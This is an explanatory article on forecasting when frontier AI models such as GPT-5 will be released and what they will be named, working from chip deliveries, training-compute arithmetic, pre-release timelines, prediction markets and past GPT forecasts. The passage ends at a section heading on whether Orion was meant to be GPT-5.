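# Forecasting When the Next Frontier AI Models Will Arrive, and Under What Names, from Compute Plans

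## From chip deliveries to a model's release date

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI makes the GPT series, Anthropic makes Claude, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, makes Grok. These companies disclose little about a model before they release it, and often not much afterwards. But training one takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which have to be supplied, housed and powered months or years before the release, and much of this happens in public. Forecasters therefore try to use chip orders, data centres and power supplies to estimate when the next model will arrive and how large it will be. Some also guess its version number, because each whole GPT number up to GPT-4 took about a hundred times the training compute of the one before.

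Training has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data, which produces a base model that has absorbed a lot of information but is awkward to use. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and reason at length, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Pretraining has usually taken most of the compute. A company can also post-train the same base model again and release the result as a new model, without a new data centre. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, assumed that this extra training took between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute for OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3.

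Outsiders see the compute first because large buildings are hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks construction through permits and other public records, and treats it as an early signal of how fast a developer's capacity will grow. OpenAI has also disclosed the total power of the computers it uses, which was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts those figures into the equivalent of 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that dominated AI training in 2023 and 2024. Dividing power by chips gives about 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2023 and only 1.1 in 2025, because newer chips do more work per watt. To convert a building's power into a chip count, a forecaster therefore also has to know which hardware generation will fill it.

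### The compute formula

Once the chips are known, the rest is multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number a chip performs each second. People write large FLOP totals in the form 2e25, meaning a 2 followed by 25 zeros. Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data, for each other and for repairs.

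GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, makes a good first example. Outside estimates put its training cluster at up to 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, each with a peak of about 3.1e14 FLOP/s. A run of 95 days lasts 8.2 million seconds. With utilisation at 35%:

24,000 × 3.1e14 × 0.35 × 8.2e6 ≈ 2.1e25 FLOP

Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, estimate almost the same total, 2.15e25 FLOP, from about 20,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days. The smaller cluster would need about 42% utilisation to reach that total. The utilisation rates implied by the two cluster sizes are both believable, so the disagreement over the chip count matters little here.

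The next size of cluster had 100,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 1e15 FLOP/s. Four months is 10.4 million seconds, and at 40% utilisation the sum is:

100,000 × 1e15 × 0.40 × 1.04e7 ≈ 4e26 FLOP

That is about twenty times the compute used to train GPT-4. At $2 per chip-hour, a typical rental price in 2024, the run would cost about $580 million.

A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. The H100 does about 1e15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice that on 8-bit ones. Patel and Nishball's figure for a 100-day run on the same cluster, 6e26, assumes the 8-bit format. Two estimates of the same run can therefore differ by nearly a factor of two because they assume different formats. The 40% figure also varies. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for pretraining on the H800,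 a version of the H100 with slower connections, and even less for reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time generating text.

The errors also multiply. After OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Epoch AI estimated that it was trained on a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, the low ends of both ranges give 1.2e26 FLOP and the high ends give 5.7e26, nearly five times as much.

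### The chain of dates

Chips are announced well before they are delivered. Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022, and systems began to ship that October. It announced the next generation, Blackwell, in March 2024 and began production shipments around the end of the year. It is reasonable to expect a new generation to begin shipping seven to ten months after its announcement, though deliveries take longer to reach large volumes.

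The site is built while the chips are being delivered, so the slower of the two sets the date. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 150 megawatts. In June 2024, according to Patel and Nishball, no single data-centre building had room for a new load of that size, so xAI was converting an old factory in Memphis, Tennessee. A conversion can take months. For a new campus with a new grid connection, a safer but rough allowance is one to three years.

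The cluster then has to be made to run reliably. The chips in a training run work in step, so a fault in one place can stop all of them. Patel and Nishball calculate that if each network link fails on average once in five years, a new cluster of 100,000 chips will have its first failure after about 26 minutes. Engineers save the model's state at intervals to limit the damage, but a failure still loses all the work since the last save. With one save every hundred steps, a badly timed failure wastes 229 chip-days of work. Most leading companies have instead written software that lets a replacement machine copy the lost state from a neighbour's memory, so the run loses only a step or so. They also keep spare machines running, since a repair can take anything from hours to days. Nobody publishes how long it typically takes to make a new cluster reliable. A few weeks to several months is a guess,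 with Nvidia's GB200 racks towards the long end because one failed chip could take down all 72 in a rack.

Pretraining took 90 to 100 days for GPT-4. Epoch estimates that it took up to five and a half months for GPT-4.5, probably between May and September 2024.

The pre-release period then covers post-training, safety tests and, since 2026, sometimes a government review. GPT-4 finished pretraining in August 2022 and came out seven months later. The gap for GPT-4.5 was about five months, if Epoch's date for the end of the run is right. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been trained nine to twelve months earlier. The first version had been public for seven of those months, so the gap was two to five months (longer, if Amodei meant the updated version of October 2024). When Denain and Wu match a company's spending on compute to the models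 it paid for, they assume a lag of one quarter. A range of two to seven months covers all of these cases, and its width is a large part of why release dates are hard to forecast.

External safety tests take up surprisingly little of the time before a model's release. The best collection of dates is miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled with the help of an AI model that quotes the developers' and testers' own reports. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had GPT-4.5 for seven days. It got GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release on 7 August, and spent three of those weeks evaluating it. The UK government's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations,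 and few entries on the list come near that. The list leaves out every model whose testers gave no dates, so its entries may not be typical. Testing can also overlap with post-training. Outside testers had early versions of GPT-4o, for example, about ten weeks before its launch.

Government review is the newest step before a model's release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give federal agencies access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". The public gets the models after those partners, so the total delay can be longer than 30 days. The order creates no licensing requirement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and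 national security risks, but not open models. The administration finalised the framework that month, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished on 10 September, so forecasters cannot look up how long a review should take.

In an early case, reported on 26 June 2026 by Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, the administration wanted OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. The public launch came on 9 July, less than two weeks after the news broke, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*. Companies can delay their own releases for longer, as Anthropic chose to do in a case that no one could have predicted from satellite images. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would hold back its latest model for six more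 weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and perhaps longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory, as CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported.

| Link | Typical duration | Basis | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip announced to first deliveries | 7–10 months | Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell | Both ends, from Nvidia's statements and sales |
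| Site built and powered (in parallel) | Months for a conversion, 1–3 years for a new campus | Rough allowance | Most of it: permits, construction, power supply |
| Cluster made reliable | Weeks to several months | Guess | Almost nothing |
| Pretraining | 3–5½ months | Patel and Nishball; Epoch AI | Little, unless the company or a leak gives the start |
| Whole pre-release period | 2–7 months | GPT-4, GPT-4.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Little until the release |
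| External safety tests (within it) | 3 working days to 4 weeks | miclchen | Usually only afterwards, in published reports |
| Government review (within it) | Up to 30 days before partners get access | The White House | Only through leaks or company statements |

Pretraining and the pre-release period together take between five months and about a year from the day the cluster is ready. For GPT-4.5, they took about nine months, and the model came out nearly three years after the announcement of the H100, the chip used to train it. The early steps are visible to the public, but the last year or so before release is mostly hidden.

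### How long a training run is worth continuing

A company could get more compute from the same cluster by letting the run go on longer, and up to a point that pays. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out where the point lies. Suppose a model has to be ready by a fixed date. A run of length L has to start L years before that date, with the chips and training methods of the time. If hardware and algorithms together improve at a rate g, then whatever the company starts with is only e^(−gL) as good as what it could have had by waiting until the deadline. The value of the run is its length multiplied by that handicap:

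value = L · e^(−gL)

The slope of this curve is e^(−gL) · (1 − gL), which is zero when L = 1/g. A run shorter than 1/g wastes time when the chips could have been working, while a longer one locks in old technology and will be overtaken by a competitor who starts later.

At fourfold improvement a year, g is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, and the best length is 0.72 years, or just under nine months. In a later update, Epoch AI gets nearly the same result, 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2. It estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and computing per dollar improves by a factor of 1.35, which multiply to about 4.

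The answer depends heavily on which trends g includes. With better hardware alone, Sevilla and colleagues found a limit of 3.6 years. Adding their 2022 estimate of algorithmic progress cut it to 1.2 years, and adding the growth of companies' budgets cut it to six and a half months. Epoch has since given budgets less weight, arguing that a company can add newly bought chips in the middle of a run. Changing the training method halfway is harder, so the argument depends mostly on algorithmic progress, which is also the least certain number. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of it, which range from a little under 3 times a year to Amodei's guess of about 4. Combined with Epoch's hardware figure, they give a best length of seven to nine months.

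Most known runs have been much shorter than the best length of about nine months, but this is only weak evidence against the theory, because the curve is nearly flat around its peak. At fourfold improvement a year, a two-month run has half the value of the best possible run, a four-month run has 79%, and a six-month run has 94%, the same as a run of a full year. Stopping early therefore loses little value, and there are good reasons to do it. Long runs have more chances to fail, plans change, and a finished model can start earning money. Epoch assumes runs of two to nine months in its projections of training compute to 2030. That range fits the curve well, since it ends near the peak and excludes the shorter runs that lose more than half the value.

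The model treats hardware as improving smoothly, although it improves in jumps when a new generation ships. Sevilla and colleagues expect this simplification to shift the best run length by a few months at times. They also assume that the company buys its chips. A company that rents a small part of a large cloud does better to wait and then use many more chips for a short time. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, but their largest runs fill much of a site, so the reasoning for companies that buy chips probably still applies to them.

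The argument is mainly useful to forecasters as a ceiling on training time. The training time of the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects it to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once training time reaches the limit, further growth has to come from more or better chips, and a forecast that reaches a large FLOP total by assuming an eighteen-month run deserves suspicion.

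### How much of the compute goes into the final run

The formula gives the compute a set of chips could put into one model if they did nothing else, but most of a company's chips are used for other work. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models for users). Epoch AI pieced these figures together from press reports of documents shown to investors. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion, roughly 10%, paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, basic research and models that were never released.

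Like OpenAI, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spent only a minority of their R&D compute budgets on final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate the shares at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, based on the spending both companies disclosed in filings when they went public in January 2026. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of actual FLOP than of spending. The sample is only three companies, and the MiniMax estimate depends heavily on one video model whose training cost is very uncertain. Still, the estimates would have to be far off for final runs to make up most of the spending at these companies.

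How a lab divides its compute has a large effect on a forecast. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's median estimate. If all of them trained one model for four months at 40% utilisation, the formula would give 7e27 FLOP. But OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about equally between R&D and inference. If half of the fleet goes to R&D, and a tenth of that half to final training runs, a whole year yields about 1.1e27 FLOP for all the models released, which is between six and seven times less than the first figure. The second figure is only an illustration, because the 10% share dates from 2024 and may well have changed since.

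This is a reason to start from a single training cluster rather than the company's total. Epoch's range for GPT-4.5's cluster, 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, is between a tenth and a quarter of what OpenAI was using by the end of 2024. Even a cluster built for training may not be used only for the model people are waiting for. The company can also use it for experiments or several smaller runs at once, or switch it to serving customers if the chips have enough memory for the models. The cluster's size sets an upper bound on the next model, but how close the company comes to that bound is a business decision that outsiders rarely learn of in time.

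### How prediction markets put a probability on a date

Prices in a prediction market reflect this sort of reasoning, along with rumours, leaks and company hints. Traders on sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens by a deadline and nothing if it does not. Suppose a contract on a model's release by 31 March trades at 40 cents. Anyone who believes the chance is 55% expects to gain 15 cents by buying. Such purchases push the price up, while sales by traders who think the chance is lower than 40% push it down. The price at which buying and selling balance is roughly the market's probability. Contracts with different deadlines show how that probability is spread over time. If release by 31 March costs 40 cents and release by 30 June costs 75, the implied chance of a release in the second quarter is 35%.

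Fees, thin trading and the cost of tying up money for months all distort these prices. For AI models, the wording of the contract matters at least as much. GPT-5.6 reached a few trusted partners before 9 July 2026 and the public on that day, so the date a contract paid out would have depended on how it defined a release. A contract on a model called GPT-6 pays nothing if the company finishes the expected model on time but gives it another name.

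## The pattern from GPT-1 to GPT-4 and the GPT-5 forecasts built on it

Until 2025, the number in a GPT model's name looked like a rough measure of its training compute. OpenAI had released four whole-numbered models in under five years, each trained with far more compute than the one before, and people trying to predict when GPT-5 would arrive had little other evidence. Some extrapolated from the gaps between release dates, while others tried to estimate when OpenAI would have enough chips for another compute increase of the same size.

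| Model | Release date | Days since previous model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 11 June 2018 | – | 8e19 | – |
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 248 | 1.2e21 | 15 |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 469 | 3e23 | 250 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 1,020 | 2.1e25 | 70 |

OpenAI published its calculation for GPT-1, which used eight graphics chips, each with a peak of 1.2e13 FLOP/s, for 30 days at 33% utilisation, or about 8e19 FLOP in total. The GPT-3 figure is the one tmychow uses in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. The GPT-2 figure is less certain because it relies on one outside estimate that GPT-3 took 250 times as much compute. The GPT-4 figure is the estimate based on a cluster of up to 24,000 A100s.

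### The hundredfold rule

The multiples in the last column are 15, 250 and 70, which the hundredfold rule rounds generously to 100 for each whole number. Their geometric mean, the suitable average for multiples, is 64. It depends only on the figures for GPT-1 and GPT-4, so the doubtful GPT-2 figure doesn't affect it, but an error in the GPT-4 figure would. Epoch AI's *Estimation* classes the GPT-4 figure as "Speculative" because it rests on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. That label stands for a 90% range of a factor of 31 in either direction. Taken literally, this means GPT-4 used between 2 and 2,000 times as much compute as GPT-3, though the reports about its cluster agree too well for either extreme to be plausible. Three multiples would still be a weak basis for a rule even if outsiders knew them exactly.

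OpenAI's own staff used the rule, at least loosely. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes a participant in a discussion of how the company trained GPT-4.5, who described a convention of treating "each major number of GPT as a 100x increment". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave a vaguer version on the day GPT-4.5 came out, in the interview *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (Kantrowitz, 2025). Asked why the model was not GPT-5, Chen said that OpenAI tries to follow the trend, in which a half step, such as the one from 3 to 3.5, matches the gain expected from ten times the compute, together with efficiency improvements. If efficiency counts, a model can get the next number with much less than 100 times the raw compute, and the number of chips is a weaker guide to the name. Both explanations came only once GPT-4.5 was out, and most people forecasting GPT-5 in 2023 and 2024 were working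 from the pattern alone.

### Extending the gaps

The gaps between the four releases were 248, 469 and 1,020 days, so each was about twice as long as the one before. Doubling the last gap again puts GPT-5 2,040 days after GPT-4, in October 2028. But three gaps are compatible with almost any rule. GPT-5 would come on 28 December 2025 if the last gap repeated, or on 13 October 2024 if the next gap equalled the average of the three. The earliest and latest of these dates are four years apart.

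The doubling also depends on what counts as a release. The table uses 28 May 2020 for GPT-3, the date of its paper. OpenAI opened the model to a private group of developers two weeks later, and to the public only on 18 November 2021. Using that last date, the gaps are 248, 1,008 and 481 days, which no longer double.

GPT-4's date was partly a choice too, because OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and then held it for about seven months. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts that August to look for dangerous behaviour, and eventually used more than 50. It was still running its own adversarial tests on 10 March 2023, four days before the launch. It also kept changing the model, and the system card compares an early version with the safer launch version. The seven months account for about 200 of the 1,020 days between GPT-3 and GPT-4. If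 OpenAI had released GPT-4 as soon as training finished, the gap would have been around 800 days, and doubling it would have put GPT-5 in early 2027.

A better way to forecast the date is to start from how fast compute grows. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the growth at fivefold a year for the models that use the most compute. At that rate a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years (ln 100 / ln 5), which, counted from GPT-4's release, points to January 2026. This is still an extrapolation, but it gives some reason why the next model should take that long.

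### What a hundredfold step would need

From GPT-1 to GPT-4, training compute grew about 250,000-fold. OpenAI used some 3,000 times as many chips, each chip was 26 times as fast, and the run lasted about three times as long. Most of the growth came from buying or renting more chips, which was getting harder. Because the H100 was only about three times as fast as the A100, another hundredfold step in a run of the same length would need around thirty times as many chips as GPT-4 used.

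Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, did this calculation in a post of 22 April 2024 that Wccftech reported. A hundred times GPT-4's compute is about 2e27 FLOP, which Hendrycks equated to three months on about a million H100s. That estimate is cautious because it implies a utilisation of only 27%. At 40%, about 660,000 chips would be enough.

Either number was far beyond what OpenAI had. All the computers OpenAI was using at the end of 2023 were equivalent to 103,000 H100s, by Epoch AI's conversion. Training GPT-5 on all of them would have taken 19 months. A year later, the fleet was nearly four times as large and could have finished in five months, but that would have left no computers for experiments or paying customers. Hendrycks doubted that OpenAI had a million-chip cluster ready and thought a release in 2024 unlikely.

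Wccftech instead expected OpenAI to release GPT-4.5 that year, since a half step would need only ten times GPT-4's compute. As support, it cited Dario Amodei's remark that training a leading model then cost around $1 billion. That figure is only a loose match, since ten times GPT-4's compute costs about $300 million at $2 per chip-hour. But Wccftech was right that GPT-4.5 would come before GPT-5, though it arrived on 27 February 2025, two months later than expected.

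Mikhail Parakhin, who ran advertising and web services at Microsoft, argued similarly in August 2024. Parakhin wrote that a meaningful improvement needs a model at least 20 times bigger, and that training it takes at least six months in a new data centre that takes about a year to build. A company starting from nothing that August would have finished in early 2026. Parakhin added that companies overlap these steps, so OpenAI could already be well along.

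The most careful forecast of this kind came from Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute and who applied the hundredfold rule to actual building plans in early 2025. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could train a model with about 3e26 FLOP, enough for a GPT-4.5 but not for a GPT-5. The next site, in Abilene, Texas, seemed to be preparing for 200,000 to 300,000 of Nvidia's GB200-generation chips, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Four months on the smaller number gives:

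200,000 × 2.5e15 × 0.40 × 1.04e7 ≈ 2.1e27 FLOP

This is almost exactly a hundred times GPT-4's compute. Nvidia was starting to ship the chips in bulk in early 2025. Nesov assumed that OpenAI's partners would install them as fast as xAI had installed its Memphis cluster, then allowed four months for pretraining and one for post-training. That schedule ended in November, so a model big enough to be called GPT-5 could come in late 2025 at the earliest, if OpenAI kept to its usual naming.

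One month of post-training was optimistic. If the pre-release period lasts two to seven months, Nesov's dates imply a release between December 2025 and May 2026. The name was more doubtful, because GPT-5 was rumoured at the time to be coming in late May 2025, which could not fit the rule. Nesov concluded that either OpenAI had changed its naming or the rumour referred to an earlier milestone, such as the cluster being ready for training.

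Others already suspected that the naming had changed. On 12 February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described GPT-5 as a system that would combine much of the company's technology, including o3. Some readers took this to mean a product assembled from existing models, without an enormous new training run. Nesov answered that such a system could still include a 2e27 FLOP model. Another sceptic doubted that OpenAI had ever followed a naming convention, and thought it would have called any model GPT-5 if it seemed good enough.

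Some people thought electricity would be the obstacle. In an argument that circulated in 2024, one writer started from ten times GPT-4's chip count, about 250,000 GPUs, which would draw 250 megawatts at a kilowatt each. The largest known data centre drew about 150 megawatts. Another tenfold increase would take 2.5 gigawatts and years of construction. The writer gave a slowdown only a 33% chance and expected it to come after GPT-5, but the same concern applied more strongly to Hendrycks's million H100s, which would have needed about 1.5 gigawatts.

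There were two ways around the limit. A company could spread a training run over several sites, as Google had already done with Gemini. OpenAI similarly trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single one had enough compute, according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, whom Lockwood quotes. A company could also use newer chips, which needed less power for the same work. Nesov's 200,000 GB200-generation chips would draw about 400 megawatts, while the 660,000 H100s that could do the same job would draw roughly a gigawatt.

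### Rumours and markets, 2023 to 2025

Only a minority of GPT-5 forecasts were based on compute. Many early ones came from rumour, and some of those were impossible by their own figures. In February 2023, before GPT-4 was released, Morgan Stanley analysts wrote that OpenAI was already training GPT-5 on about 25,000 GPUs, mostly A100s. That is roughly the cluster that trained GPT-4, and it would have taken about 25 years to deliver a hundred times GPT-4's training compute.

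On 27 March 2023, thirteen days after GPT-4's release, the entrepreneur Siqi Chen (2023) claimed that GPT-5 would finish training that December and that OpenAI expected it to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level ability across most tasks. Chen soon added that this was not a consensus inside OpenAI. Fox Business' *New AI upgrade could be indistinguishable from humans* changed the claim to an expected roll-out "later this year", which left no time between the end of training and release. With the same gap as GPT-4, a model that finished training in December would have come out in July 2024. Even so, Epoch AI later noted that many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

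OpenAI denied the rumour within days. On 16 May 2023 Altman told Congress, under oath, that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. If that held, training would start in mid-November at the earliest. Pretraining and the pre-release period together take five months to a year, so GPT-5 would not be released before about April 2024.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a site that pools people's probability estimates without real money, expected a later date. Their median was 25 August 2024 in Metaculus' *When will GPT5 be announced?* (2023), a version of the question that closed on 31 December 2023. They gave a 25% chance to an announcement before 18 May 2024 and a 25% chance to one after 10 February 2025. This version applied only if an attempted deepfake made major news in 2023, but that condition has no obvious bearing on the date of GPT-5.

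The expected date moved to mid-2024 after Business Insider, citing anonymous sources, reported in March that OpenAI was on track to unveil GPT-5 by then. CGTN's *OpenAI reportedly to launch 'materially better' GPT-5 in mid-2024* (2024) repeated the report, including the opinion of a chief executive who had seen a demonstration. The Decoder's *GPT-5, reportedly coming this summer, is "materially better" than GPT-4* added that OpenAI was still training the model and had not yet run internal safety tests. A summer release was just about possible if the pre-release period lasted two months, the shortest of the known cases.

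That same month, Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that OpenAI had "a lot of other important things to release first", according to Fortune (2025). Yet on 26 April 2024, four days after Hendrycks's post, the investor David Sacks still repeated gossip on the *All-In* podcast that GPT-5 would come out "any day, week or month". The prediction was wrong, as recorded by All-In Predictions (2025), a site that checks the podcast's forecasts.

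These rumours may have had some basis. According to Fortune, several news reports in late 2024 described OpenAI's new model as behind schedule and over budget, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. If so, some of the people who expected GPT-5 in 2024 had heard about a real model that ran late and was released as GPT-4.5.

In September 2024, traders in *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5?*, a market on the play-money prediction site Manifold, gave a 23% chance of a release before January 2025, 43% before February and 62% before March. GPT-4.5 came out one day before the last of these deadlines. A model with a different name would have counted only if OpenAI made it clear that this was the model everyone had expected as GPT-5, and OpenAI had by then announced GPT-5 as a separate, later release. Traders who bet on "before March"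 may have been right about the training run but lost because of the name.

The forecasts became more accurate as information from OpenAI reached the public. In November 2024 Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI, predicted after a trip to Silicon Valley that GPT-5 was at least six months away. In February 2025 Altman promised it within months. By July 2025, Manifold traders gave a 24% chance of a release before August and a 75% chance of one before September, making August the most likely month, at 51%.

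Polymarket's real-money odds of a GPT-5 release by 10 August reached 75% in the final week. Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* attributed the rise to press leaks, Altman's posts and his appearance on a podcast, and mentioned speculation that some large purchases from new accounts came from insiders. The contract's terms, which Struct reproduces, accepted a product named GPT-5 or one that people recognised as GPT-4's successor, but excluded any product labelled GPT-4.5.

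### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 877 days after GPT-4. The table compares the main forecasts with that date. The first three rows are rules that anyone could have applied to the dates or the growth in compute, and the rest are forecasts that people made at the time.

| Forecast | Made | Predicted date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps keep doubling | From GPT-4's release | October 2028 | 38 months too late |
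| Last gap repeats | From GPT-4's release | 28 December 2025 | 5 months too late |
| Hundredfold compute at fivefold growth a year | From GPT-4's release | January 2026 | 5–6 months too late |
| Metaculus, median | By December 2023 | 25 August 2024 | 11 months too early |
| Business Insider's sources | March 2024 | Mid-2024 | About a year too early |
| Manifold, 50% point | September 2024 | Mid-February 2025 | 6 months too early |
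| Nesov | Early 2025 | November 2025 at the earliest | At least 3 months too late |
| Altman | February 2025 | Within months | Right, but vague |
| Manifold, likeliest month | July 2025 | August 2025 | Right |

The closest medians came from two Metaculus questions that stayed open until the release. *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024) had 113 forecasters and a final median of 12 August 2025, five days after the release. The main question, *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023), opened the day after GPT-4's release and drew 1,229 forecasters. Their final median was 14 August, a week after the release, with half of the probability between 30 July and 12 September. We can learn little from this about how well anyone can forecast a model far in advance, because forecasters could keep updating until the release, and hints were common by the summer of 2025. The earlier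 Metaculus median, from when forecasters had much less information, missed by 347 days.

Simply repeating the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 gave a date closer to GPT-5's actual release than the more elaborate forecasts on Metaculus in 2023 or Manifold in September 2024. That may well be luck, since two other simple rules applied to the same series of gaps missed by ten months and by more than three years. Hendrycks's calculation gave no release date, but it correctly ruled out 2024 when rumours pointed to a release that summer.

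Nesov's forecast is harder to score. The date was only about three months off, and Nesov correctly warned that an earlier release would mean a change in naming. But GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so OpenAI could use the name without waiting for the chips in Abilene.

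## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, where the larger training run got the lower number

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, took about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, while GPT-5, released that August, probably took two or three times as much as GPT-4. OpenAI had never before given a higher number to a smaller training run, and forecasts that relied on the hundredfold rule could not allow for it.

### The Orion project

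OpenAI began work on GPT-4.5, known internally as Orion, with a new cluster in mind. In a video OpenAI released in April 2025, a team member said the project started "basically two years ago or so", when the team knew that a big new cluster was coming. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* quotes another remark from the video, that work began about a year before the training run. The run would therefore have started in roughly the spring of 2024, which fits Epoch AI's guess of May. This timeline is also consistent with Altman's testimony in May 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, since the team would still have been planning.

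Even the people in charge of the run could not say when it would end. New hardware fails most often in its first months, and the team started the run with known problems unsolved. Lockwood quotes a participant who recalled that the estimated finishing time on the status tracker kept changing, falling from something like two years to "something tangible". The run probably took three to five and a half months. An outsider who forecasts four months for pretraining is assuming that engineers will fix such problems during the run.

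OpenAI declined to give GPT-4.5's size or training compute at launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025). Its probable cluster implies 1.2e26 to 5.7e26 FLOP, which is 6 to 27 times GPT-4's 2.1e25. The usual figure of ten times is towards the low end of that range, but it agrees with OpenAI's chief system architect, who spoke in the video of "aiming for another 10x jump".

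An older Epoch AI table gives a much lower estimate for GPT-4.5, 6.4e25, only three times GPT-4. Epoch based it on test scores, using models with known training compute to fit a curve of score against compute for each benchmark, then reading off how much compute a typical model would need to match GPT-4.5's score. On models with known compute, the method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and sometimes by as much as 5. The middle of the hardware range is about 2.6e26, four times the score-based figure, so the method's error could just about explain the whole gap. Alternatively, GPT-4.5 may have done worse on tests than expected for its compute.

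OpenAI's description of GPT-4.5 was oddly hesitant. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) called it the company's "largest and best model for chat yet", but said it was not a replacement for GPT-4o, OpenAI's everyday model, and that developers might not have access to it for long. The technical paper stated that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model". *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI deleted that line within hours.

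Developers paid $75 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $150 per million of output to use GPT-4.5, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. That was 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o. In the first week, only developers and subscribers to the $200-a-month plan got the model, because OpenAI was "out of GPUs", as Altman wrote in a post that Quartz quoted. A company can have enough chips to train a model but too few to serve it to everyone.

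OpenAI published scores for GPT-4.5 beside those of GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model it had released a few weeks earlier:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
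| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test in the table. It cost far more than o3-mini but lost to it on the science, mathematics and bug-fixing tests, which people were watching most closely. Its clearest win was on factual questions, which depend on recall.

GPT-4.5's reception was in line with how it compared with reasoning models. Gary Marcus, an emeritus cognitive scientist at New York University and a prominent critic of language models, called it "a nothing burger". Kahn also found early users ranking it behind Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had come out the same week. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI itself judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller model of the previous autumn, and told Transformer for *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that this was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's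 point of view. But OpenAI's team said in the video that people had liked the model much more than the team had expected. Human testers did prefer its answers to GPT-4o's in 57% to 63% of cases, depending on the kind of question.

### Whether Orion was meant to be GPT-5

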